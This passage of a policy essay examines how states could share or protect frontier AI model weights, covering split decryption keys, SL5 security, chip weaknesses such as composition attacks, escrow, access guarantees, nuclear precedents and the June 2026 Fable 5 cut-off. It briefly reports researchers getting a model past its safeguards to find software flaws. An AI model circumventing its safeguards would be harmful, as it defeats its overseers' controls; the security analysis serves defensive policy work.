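| Approvals required | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Chance that refusals block the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

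Requiring all five members gives the best protection against theft, but any member can then shut the model down. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise if the members are independent. If three of them usually follow the same ally, that ally effectively controls the key. Belfield suggests a similar lock for training, in which the chips would start a job only after every party had approved it, and describes it as a way to distribute a veto.

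The weights are decrypted only inside the chip, which runs only signed code. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. In a shared facility, those two people could come from different states.

The SL5 standard's limit on how fast data can leave works well for a research laboratory but badly for a public service. The example cap given earlier, 100 kilobytes a second, lets out about 17,000 words a second, enough for about 340 users at once if each receives 50 words a second. Serving 34,000 at once would take a cap a hundred times higher, which would cut the time needed to steal 2 terabytes of weights from about 230 days to a little over two.

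Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or reporting only combined results. These help when researchers run experiments, but much less when customers are paying for the text itself. A facility that serves a whole country would have to rely mainly on its other defences, or compress its answers and accept a higher cap.

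Ordinary citizens also couldn't reach a model on the air-gapped SL5 network, so a shared facility at that level would mainly serve cleared researchers rather than act as a national AI service. Remote offices can join the network if they meet the same building rules, so each member state could have an access room at home. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can protect long-distance links from the most capable states, even with two encryption devices in a row.

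### Gaps in the hardware

The weaknesses of current chips matter more when the owner of the weights doesn't control the building. The site's operator may control the host processor that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on to isolate memory and check code. A developer with its own guards can tolerate chips that aren't designed to resist physical attacks, but that lack of resistance is a serious gap in a sealed facility or a data embassy, where the host government could take its time dismantling a chip.

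Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler weakness, which they call a composition attack. Even if a chip runs only approved operations, an attacker who controls their order can combine them to leak data. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory into a results file, and another might send out that file. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not rely on the host's processor being trustworthy, and it checks both the individual tasks and their order. According to the draft standard, no current commercial product prevents this kind of attack.

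The chip's manufacturer also keeps a form of control that none of the four arrangements removes. Under the standard, chips accept only firmware (their built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed. This blocks firmware written by an intruder, but the manufacturer could sign firmware that turns the protections off, and its home government might order it to. Five states that split a decryption key among themselves could therefore still depend on a company in one of them.

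Support for confidential computing also varies between chips. elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPU chips don't yet offer it, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. Building a facility around one manufacturer's chips avoids this variation but increases dependence on that manufacturer.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so each member would need specialists to read the code before approving its fingerprint. A state with fewer resources might have to rely on another member's specialists, which would weaken its vote.

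Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that rival states could all trust "a tall order". They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and saw some promise in a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still listed as an open question whether suitable chips would be available in time.

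### Whether pooling lowers the risk

One shared site is easier to defend than ten separate ones, but it is a more valuable target, and a thief who breaks in may take every model. Which effect is larger depends on how similar the models are.

Suppose n holders each have a yearly risk p of theft at their own sites. The first stolen model does harm H, and each further one does a fraction a of that. If P is the chance of at least one theft, the expected yearly harm from separate sites is

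H × [(1 − a)P + anp].

If the holders move into one site with yearly risk q, and a break-in there exposes all n models, the expected harm is

H × q × [1 + a(n − 1)].

With ten holders and a 10% risk at each separate site, pooling reduces expected harm if the shared site's risk stays below these levels:

| Harm from each further stolen model, compared with the first | Pooling helps if the shared site's yearly risk is below |
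|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| One-tenth | 36% |
| Half | 15% |
| The same | 10% |

The top row applies to ten copies of one model. Pooling is almost certain to help there, since a thief gains nothing from a second copy. The bottom row applies to ten models dangerous in different ways, such as one that is good at biology and another that is good at breaking into networks. In that case, pooling helps only if the shared site is safer than the separate ones were. Pooling would help in every row if the shared site held its risk to 2%, but it would not help in the last row if the site attracted enough attacks to raise its risk to 12%.

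The richer-target problem is less serious at SL5 than it first appears, because the standard already assumes a top-priority attack. It is more serious for small developers, because sharing a site with nine others could expose them to spies who might otherwise have ignored them. Strong partitions between the tenants would help, since a break-in might then expose one model instead of ten.

Pooling can also increase the number of people with access. Belfield says Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British citizen who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, haunts this debate, though he adds that several Americans also spied on the project. Belfield ranks a project run by one state as the most secure, an allied project second and private companies last. To reassure the United States, he would put the data centre on American soil and let American agencies run its security. This addresses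 the host's fear of its partners, who could still fear the host.

A shared site also carries a risk of outage, since a fire, a missile or a political dispute could cut off every tenant at once. Suppose a site has a 2% yearly risk of theft and a 5% risk of a long outage. Adding an identical second site cuts the chance that both have a long outage in the same year to 0.25%, if the outages are independent, but raises the chance of theft to about 4%. The second site would be safer if it held only an encrypted backup, with the key shares kept elsewhere until the members need it. It would still need expensive chips standing ready.

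### Sharing enrichment without sharing centrifuges

Nuclear energy has faced a similar problem for decades. Many states want reactor fuel, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Two arrangements let states get fuel without the enrichment technology.

The first is a reserve of low-enriched uranium owned by the IAEA. Kazakhstan hosts it, and a Kazakh company, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, runs it. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, it holds 90 tonnes, typically enough for one full load of a large reactor. A member state can ask for fuel if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't buy any elsewhere. Donors initially pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium* reports that the investor Warren Buffett made his share conditional on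 the IAEA raising another $100 million, and that the United States gave $50 million and the European Union $32 million.

An AI version of the fuel bank would be a model that an international body owned, kept in a neutral country and ran for any state whose provider had cut it off. The hypothetical fixed cost of SL5 is $400 million a year, more than twice what the fuel bank's donors pledged in total. Delay would be a bigger problem than cost. The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in 2010, and the last of the fuel arrived in December 2019. Uranium is still useful after nine years, but a model that took that long to arrive would be worthless. The body would therefore need a contract for regular new versions, probably from the same companies whose withdrawal it was meant to insure against.

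The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant as saying that nobody has asked for fuel since the bank opened, so the guarantee is untested. Suppliers may have behaved better because the reserve exists, or the market may have worked well enough without it. Delivery also depends on Russia and China, with which the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements. Access to a model hosted abroad would similarly depend on cables and the countries they cross.

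The other precedent, Urenco, is a working business. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom founded it in 1971, and that by the end of 2012 it supplied almost 30% of the world's enrichment services. A separate company, ETC, which Urenco owns equally with the French company Areva, designs the centrifuges and keeps the technology secret. Operators run the plants as "black boxes", without access to the technology inside the machines, and customers elsewhere buy the enrichment without seeing the centrifuges.

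France joined through a treaty signed in Cardiff in 2005, and the text in the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) answers most of the questions a shared AI facility would face:

- A committee with one representative from each of the four governments decides unanimously on security procedures and on any transfer of the technology to other countries.
- Owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information.
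- A government agency that suspects a leak must promptly tell the other governments, investigate and report what it has done to prevent another.
- ETC may not discriminate between customers or plants within the four countries.
- Any French plant that uses the centrifuges must accept IAEA safeguards, although France is a nuclear-armed state.

Urenco and Areva remained competitors while relying on the same guarded technology. Rival AI developers could likewise entrust their weights to one secure host whose owners are barred from looking at them.

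Newer entrants would dislike the treaty's rule that the four governments may not support commercial centrifuge research outside ETC unless they have first offered ETC the project and it has declined. The rule limits the number of places that hold secrets, but it also protects the established company. A similar clause in an AI treaty would improve security by making new developers ask an incumbent for permission.

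Urenco's record on theft is mixed. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge know-how from the Netherlands that was later used in secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. Hibbs and Rengifo consider the present protections relatively robust, but the governments tightened them after the losses, too late to protect secrets that had already spread. The black boxes aren't completely closed either, because ETC has shared some classified details with nuclear regulators who had to confirm the plants were safe, and with people building the centrifuges. AI safety testers would similarly need to look inside a sealed facility, and each of them would be another possible source of leaks.

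All four governments in the Cardiff treaty are rich and have capable security services. Customers in other countries can use the service but have no vote. As a model for AI, Urenco shows that a few trusted states can share a dangerous technology for profit, but less-resourced states are asking for more than that.

### Hosting for newer developers

A shared facility would appeal to a newer developer mainly because it costs less. On the earlier assumptions, ten developers with revenue of $300 million each would pay $406 million a year each for SL5 on their own, or about $4.1 billion in total. In one facility they would pay the fixed $400 million once, plus $6 million each for the part that grows with revenue. If keeping the tenants apart costs another $30 million each, the total is $760 million, or $76 million per developer.

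That is still a quarter of each company's revenue, so most of them would need help. But if each paid 3% of its revenue, as in the earlier funding proposal, the fund would have to provide about $670 million a year instead of almost $4 billion. The $30 million is a guess, and sharing would save much less if every tenant needed its own building and guards. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether weight enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. Nobody sells hosting at SL5 yet, so there is no market price to check these numbers against.

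Commercial services with some of the features needed already exist at lower levels of security. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which hides a customer's prompts and the model's responses from the company that supplies the computers. A developer could use the same kind of chip to hide its weights from a cloud operator. Anthropic, which described such tools with the security company Pattern Labs in 2025, gives weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt them. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. If they do, newer developers may later be able to rent similar systems without paying for the early engineering.

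Many of the companies able to offer such hosting also compete with their tenants. Google, for example, runs a large cloud business and develops its own frontier models. Encryption would stop an honest host from reading a rival's weights, but the host would still know how much computing power its tenant used and when. The European Commission, on competition grounds, barred shareholders of the centrifuge company ETC from giving its managers commercial data. A cloud company could partly address the problem in a similar way, by putting its secure hosting in a separate business that may not tell the parent company what its tenants do.

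A government-run facility would avoid the conflict with competitors, and could offer vetted staff and intelligence that no private host has. No such facility is open to newer developers at SL5, and Nevo's plan for American government facilities is still a proposal. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information published in January, lists theft of model weights among the attacks it wants to prevent. The replies will guide a research programme led by the technology ministry (DSIT), the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to techUK's *Member roundtable*. DSIT is also looking for a site for a public AI supercomputer. Its *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* asks candidates to show that they can operate the machine securely, but ordinary secure operation falls far short of SL5, and the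 document does not commit the ministry to building it.

A host that only runs finished models protects the weights only after training. A thief who copies them from wherever the developer trained the model has no reason to attack the secure facility later. A newer developer would therefore need to train at the facility too, which takes many more chips and occupies them for months. With ten tenants, the facility would also need a rule for who trains first. A developer that waits six months for its turn may fall behind by about as much as it would have by building its own security.

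## What states give up when a foreign provider secures their models

A state that rents a foreign model, or stores its own weights in a foreign facility, avoids most of the cost of SL5 but gives up some control. The provider or its government may cut off access. The provider may also be able to inspect the state's data, and foreign law may govern the service. Switching to another provider can be slow and expensive, and the state's own people may never learn to do the work themselves.

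| Cost | The state rents a foreign model | A foreigner guards the state's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The state loses the model | The state loses that copy, but can run another if it kept one |
| Inspection of data | The provider can keep questions and answers | The host may see users' data, and might copy the weights |
| Foreign law | Laws of the provider's home country | Laws of the host country and the chip manufacturer's |
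| Difficulty of switching | Staff must adapt and retest software for another model | The state must find or build another secure site |
| Lost skills | Building and running models | Guarding them |

Some security measures increase what states give up. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Encryption that hid the data from Anthropic would make this monitoring much harder.

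A state that hosts a foreign provider's models on its own soil is still exposed to foreign law. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that hosting American services in France might help in negotiations but wouldn't prevent a cut-off. It also raises concerns about skills, because French developers have few opportunities to design or even evaluate frontier models. A state without people who have this experience can't check a foreign host's security claims and would struggle to take over if the host withdrew.

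### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to help them defend against hackers.

On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person. The order applied worldwide and included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

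The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Scoop* quotes an official saying the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It has an obvious interest in this account, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some officials involved also came to doubt the alarm and thought the document behind it was misleading. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason for the order, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but this claim comes from a single source.

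The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to people from every foreign country. The department had also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

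Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see only a model's answers, never its weights or code, so saying that they receive the technology is a stretch. The government could reply that someone might use the answers to train an imitation. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so courts are unlikely to be much help against a cut-off this short.

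On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

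The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. It also promised the US government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly more restricted service, on terms their own governments had no part in negotiating.

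The immediate damage was probably modest. Woodward and Rogoyski say that some businesses had to stop mid-task, but both models had been out for only three days and customers could switch to Anthropic's older ones. A government that had relied on a model for two years and had no substitute would have suffered much more.

### Allied reactions and later policy

Allied politicians mostly treated the episode as a warning about dependence. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power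 with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. French president Emmanuel Macron favoured a joint effort with India, according to Tom's Hardware.

Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that it targeted foreigners because of the legal tool the administration used, not because Washington wanted to single out its allies. He points out that the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans. It had no obvious legal power to order this, but export controls let it quickly restrict access by foreigners. The models then became unavailable to Americans as well.

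This is a convincing account of the motive, though Christakis accepts that the dependence is real. An access agreement that promised allies the same treatment as Americans wouldn't have kept the models running in June, because Americans lost them too. Allies would need a promise about notice, or about what stays available during an investigation.

On 3 June, before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed a package to strengthen European technology. The package is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that the Commission hadn't confirmed how to finance the estimated €422 billion of investment, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

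Washington kept the option of restricting access to models. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, had told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June order and did not need to. He said companies now knew that if they avoided the government's voluntary review process, his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that plans to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos are continuing, but that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called for Australia and the United States' other closest intelligence partners to get priority access, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

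The same month, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) says the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security* adds that they want to reduce excessive dependence by diversifying suppliers. Neither outlet reports any guarantee of access to American models, so the allies share responsibility for protecting the technology, apparently without a firm right to use it.

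### How much independence a state can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with little AI capability can't realistically train models at the frontier. They recommend cheaper kinds of control.

| What the state controls | What it pays for | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic machines for open or licensed models used by government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Revocation |
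| Data and rules | Control of data and legal power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| National models | Adapting open models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign companies |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use models |

These prices don't appear to include security against state attackers. If SL5 costs at least $400 million a year, as assumed earlier, protecting a licensed frontier model would cost more than the machines that run it. The budget in the first row is therefore realistic for open models but not for covered weights.

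Woodward and Rogoyski use the United Kingdom to show how dependent even a rich state with strong research can be. The government has committed £2 billion to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British companies are using Isambard-AI to build an open national model, and the country has respected institutes for testing AI. Despite all this, British users lost access to Fable 5 in June. Woodward and Rogoyski think a state like this remains exposed mainly in its diplomacy, because it lacks a reliable agreement with Washington.

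Other countries' programmes also depend heavily on foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects had at least one foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. According to the index, a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up dependent on another part of the American technology industry. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

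The 70% figure doesn't show how many projects a foreign government could switch off. A country that buys American chips can usually keep running them after a dispute, though it may have trouble replacing them in five years, while a country that only rents a model can lose access the same day. Domestic machines therefore considerably reduce the risk of a sudden cut-off, even if the country still depends on foreign suppliers in the long run.

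### Local copies and the risk of theft

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of fallback models locally, with enough machines to run them, because a provider can close a hosted service as easily as it can cut off access to a model. But strict weight security favours as few copies as possible. If ten states each held a copy of one dangerous model with a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 18%. At a 30% risk each, it would be 97%.

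The conflict disappears if the fallback is an open model, because its weights are already public and don't need protection from theft. The state still needs hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so a 64-chip group would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. A whole government would need many groups, plus staff and electricity.

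Whether a fallback is worth paying for depends mostly on how long a cut-off would last. Suppose a state loses $5 million a day without its usual model, a fallback avoids 60% of the loss, and there is a 20% chance of a cut-off each year. The fallback then saves an average of about $11 million a year if the cut-off lasts 18 days, and $219 million if it lasts a full year. A fallback that costs $50 million a year pays for itself only if cut-offs last longer than about 83 days on average. What happened in June 2026 is a weak reason on its own to spend that much, but the possibility of a long dispute is a good one.

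The supply of new open models isn't guaranteed either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, which prompted the open letters from technology companies in July. Beijing could also stop its developers from publishing their best work. Compliance Week argues that China could control which models cross its borders with few additions to its existing rules. A treaty limiting open release could also cut off the supply, and the models already downloaded would then fall further behind each year.

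Regular releases of weaker models would let dependent states update their fallbacks without anyone publishing the most dangerous weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American developers commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. In return, the developers would get protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. Woodward and Rogoyski think much routine cyber defence, such as reviewing code and deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model. But they warn that a weaker model won't let a state keep up with the best-equipped attackers.

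### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only under agreed conditions. A provider could store an encrypted copy of the model weights in the user state and split the key among several independent parties, who would release it if the provider or its government cut off access without a permitted reason.

This would be much safer than giving every state a working copy. Suppose ten poorly protected states hold encrypted copies of the same model. Each year there is a 5% chance of a cut-off that releases all ten, after which each copy has a 30% risk of theft that year. After a release, the chance of at least one theft is 97%, so the yearly risk is 5% × 97%, or about 4.9%. Adding a chance of about 0.9% that a thief obtains enough shares of the key, as in the earlier example with three of five approvals, keeps the total below 6%. Ten working copies in well-guarded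 sites would carry an 18% yearly risk of at least one theft.

The low average is a little misleading, because theft would be almost certain in the year of a release. To prevent the theft, each state would have to keep a secure facility and expensive chips ready, which would bring back most of the cost that renting was supposed to avoid. The provider would also have to deposit each new version, and the state would need a way to test that the encrypted file contained the promised model.

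Agreeing on the conditions for release would be even harder. In June the American government said it was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. A state that held the weights could remove those safeguards, so an automatic release would have given foreigners what Washington was trying to withhold. An independent panel could decide whether a cut-off had a genuine safety reason, but Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Few governments would let a foreign panel overrule them on evidence they considered secret.

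A waiting period would avoid some of these disputes. If the key holders could act only after 90 days, an 18-day safety recall would not trigger a release. The United States would still have to authorise the export in advance and agree not to order American key holders to refuse. It might do this for a few close allies, but is much less likely to for a state it wouldn't trust to guard the weights.

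### Guaranteed access

An access guarantee is a promise to keep a service available, except under stated conditions. It requires no extra copies of the weights, so it fits strict security best. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies and compensation if access ends. They also want the United States to preserve access for allied cyber defenders when it restricts everyone else.

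A useful guarantee could be fairly narrow. The provider might promise 30 days' notice except in an emergency, and keep an older model running while officials investigated the newest one. This would have required little of the United States in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed online anyway. For a poorer state, a guarantee would also need to limit the price, because a right to buy access is of little use if the provider can double what it charges.

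A government can break a guarantee. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades. If American assurances weren't enough for Europe, a clause about AI models probably won't satisfy everyone.

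Guarantees are more credible when both sides have something to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in machines for making advanced chips, and to Taiwan's dominance in manufacturing the chips. Governments with this kind of leverage could demand access in return for supplies. Most states with fewer resources have nothing comparable, so they would need to negotiate as a group or rely on a treaty that gave every member the same terms.

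For most states, the sensible choice is to use an open model for essential services and negotiate a guarantee for any stronger model. Escrow suits only the few states that could protect the weights after receiving them.

### Whether it could happen again

Critics of the case for more independence can argue that June 2026 was an exception. Anthropic restored the models within weeks, and the legal basis for the order is weak. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. Kessler's testimony supports them, and so does another American developer's decision in June to limit a new model to trusted partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes that developer as calling the limit a "short-term step".

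The French AI and Digital Council also gives two earlier examples of American restrictions on digital services. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela because of a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. These cases make it hard to describe what happened in June as unique, but they involved sanctions on one country and one person, so they don't show that Washington would cut off a whole ally for long.

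Another argument is that American companies will resist cut-offs because they need foreign customers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers after the ban. Commercial pressure may well have helped shorten the shutdown, and Anthropic clearly wanted its customers back. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government overrode the company's interests in June. Commercial pressure also protects small states the least, because a provider loses very little revenue by dropping a country that spends $5 million a year.

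Companies can withdraw a service for commercial reasons too. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier developers financially fragile because they depend heavily on investors, and warn that some could go out of business or sell themselves to another company. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to test regularly whether they can switch to a domestic open model.

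### What a state loses without protection

A state can lose more control by refusing foreign help than by accepting it. It can't undo the theft of its model, but a host that locks it out can later restore access. A state that can't protect dangerous weights at home should therefore usually prefer a foreign host, unless it thinks the host is the most likely thief.

Refusing to rent foreign models also has drawbacks. Christakis says that advising against them now would be counterproductive for cyber defence, because banks and hospitals need the best tools to find flaws before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. A government also loses practical control when it can't keep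 its own systems running. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Costa Rica's government declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its computer systems.

This argument is easy to overstate. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poorer state would almost certainly protect itself better by fixing basic weaknesses, which most successful attacks still exploit, than by training a model. A state can do much of that work without a frontier model, so losing access to one for a few weeks would not leave it defenceless.

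Foreign protection can also be temporary or partial. A state that places its weights abroad can keep the decryption keys and an encrypted backup at home, and insist on the right to remove the weights at short notice. It can require the host to train the state's engineers and let them work at the site. After several years the state might have enough skilled people to run its own secure facility, though it would still have to pay to build it.

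## Two-tier technology controls and the charge of discrimination

A state may have good reasons to let a foreign host guard its model but still resent a treaty that leaves it no other choice. Governments have made similar complaints since the 1960s, mostly about nuclear technology. They usually object to two-tier regimes, which are control systems that give one group of states rights denied to another.

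Unequal treatment isn't always unfair. Only people with a licence may drive, and hardly anyone minds, because skill affects safety, almost any adult can take the test, and drivers have to obey traffic laws in return. A rule that only people who were driving before 1967 may drive would be much harder to defend. Controls on technology can go wrong in the same ways, so a charge of discrimination comes down to three questions:

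- Relevance: does the line between the groups depend on something that affects the danger?
- Entry: can an excluded state qualify by doing things that are within its power?
- Reciprocity: do the favoured states accept real duties in return?

The answers show how fair a regime is, but not whether the world is better off with it, since even an unfair regime might prevent a war.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

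The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has this kind of cut-off date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
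|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May have them, but may not pass them on or help others get them | May not make or acquire them |
| Inspections | No duty under the treaty | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | Full right to it | The same right, "without discrimination" |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | The same |
| Changing the treaty | Each can block an amendment | Only members of the IAEA's board can each block one |

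The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for recognising nuclear-weapon states has little to do with how safely a state guards its weapons or how likely it is to use them, so it is a poor basis for treating states differently. The treaty's defenders can reply that no treaty in 1968 could have made the five nuclear-weapon states disarm, and that a cutoff date already in the past at least gave no state a reason to rush to test a bomb.

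The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no new state can join that group. But any other state can join the treaty as a non-nuclear party and claim a share of peaceful nuclear technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament in return for other states forgoing nuclear weapons, but it sets no timetable. Non-nuclear states could threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five made no progress, until the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

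Some states were unhappy with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start. When the UN General Assembly voted on it in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil and Argentina, according to the IAEA. France also abstained, although it was one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so an abstention wasn't always a protest against exclusion.

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the American reply

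India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they make the five recognized nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence wouldn't work in India if it works in the West.

His complaint extends to the allies that the five protect. By his count, nuclear protection covers Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and leaves out only Africa and southern Asia. He calls these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He also accuses the five of breaking their side of the bargain. They had carried out more than 2,000 tests before supporting a test ban, and China had passed nuclear technology to Pakistan without penalty.

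Singh makes a strong case on relevance and reciprocity, but it supports two opposite remedies. If the line between the groups is arbitrary, the five could disarm or other states could arm. Singh says he prefers universal disarmament, yet he defends India's decision to arm and titles one section "Join the Club".

Some South Asians rejected Singh's reasoning. A critic in the magazine Himal argued that India was safer in 1998 than a decade earlier because of better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, and that it had simply copied the nuclear states. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests partly to a widespread public desire for international recognition. These motives make Singh's sincerity doubtful, but the 1967 date is still arbitrary.

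Talbott (1998), the deputy secretary of state who was then negotiating with Singh, gave the American reply in *U.S. Diplomacy in South Asia*. He concedes that the five states' monopoly "might look discriminatory" from India or Pakistan. He points out that the United States and Russia had already dismantled or deactivated 18,000 nuclear weapons and were prepared to cut their long-range arsenals by 80% from Cold War levels. This is some evidence of reciprocity, though the two countries had built most of those weapons after signing the treaty, and kept thousands.

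Talbott's better argument is about fairness to other states. Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine had given up nuclear weapons or the ambition to build them. He says recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would break faith with them and encourage others to "blast" their way into the group. This explains why an unfair division between nuclear-weapon states and the rest is so hard to change later, though it doesn't justify the original division. A treaty on model weights could have the same problem. If a state agreed not to hold covered weights and its neighbour refused, the first state would feel cheated when the neighbour received a funded facility.

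### The exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of states that export nuclear material and equipment and follow common rules about whom they supply. They founded it after India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Their guidelines normally require a non-nuclear buyer to accept international inspections of all its nuclear activities. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and wouldn't open its military sites to inspectors, so it couldn't buy from the group's members.

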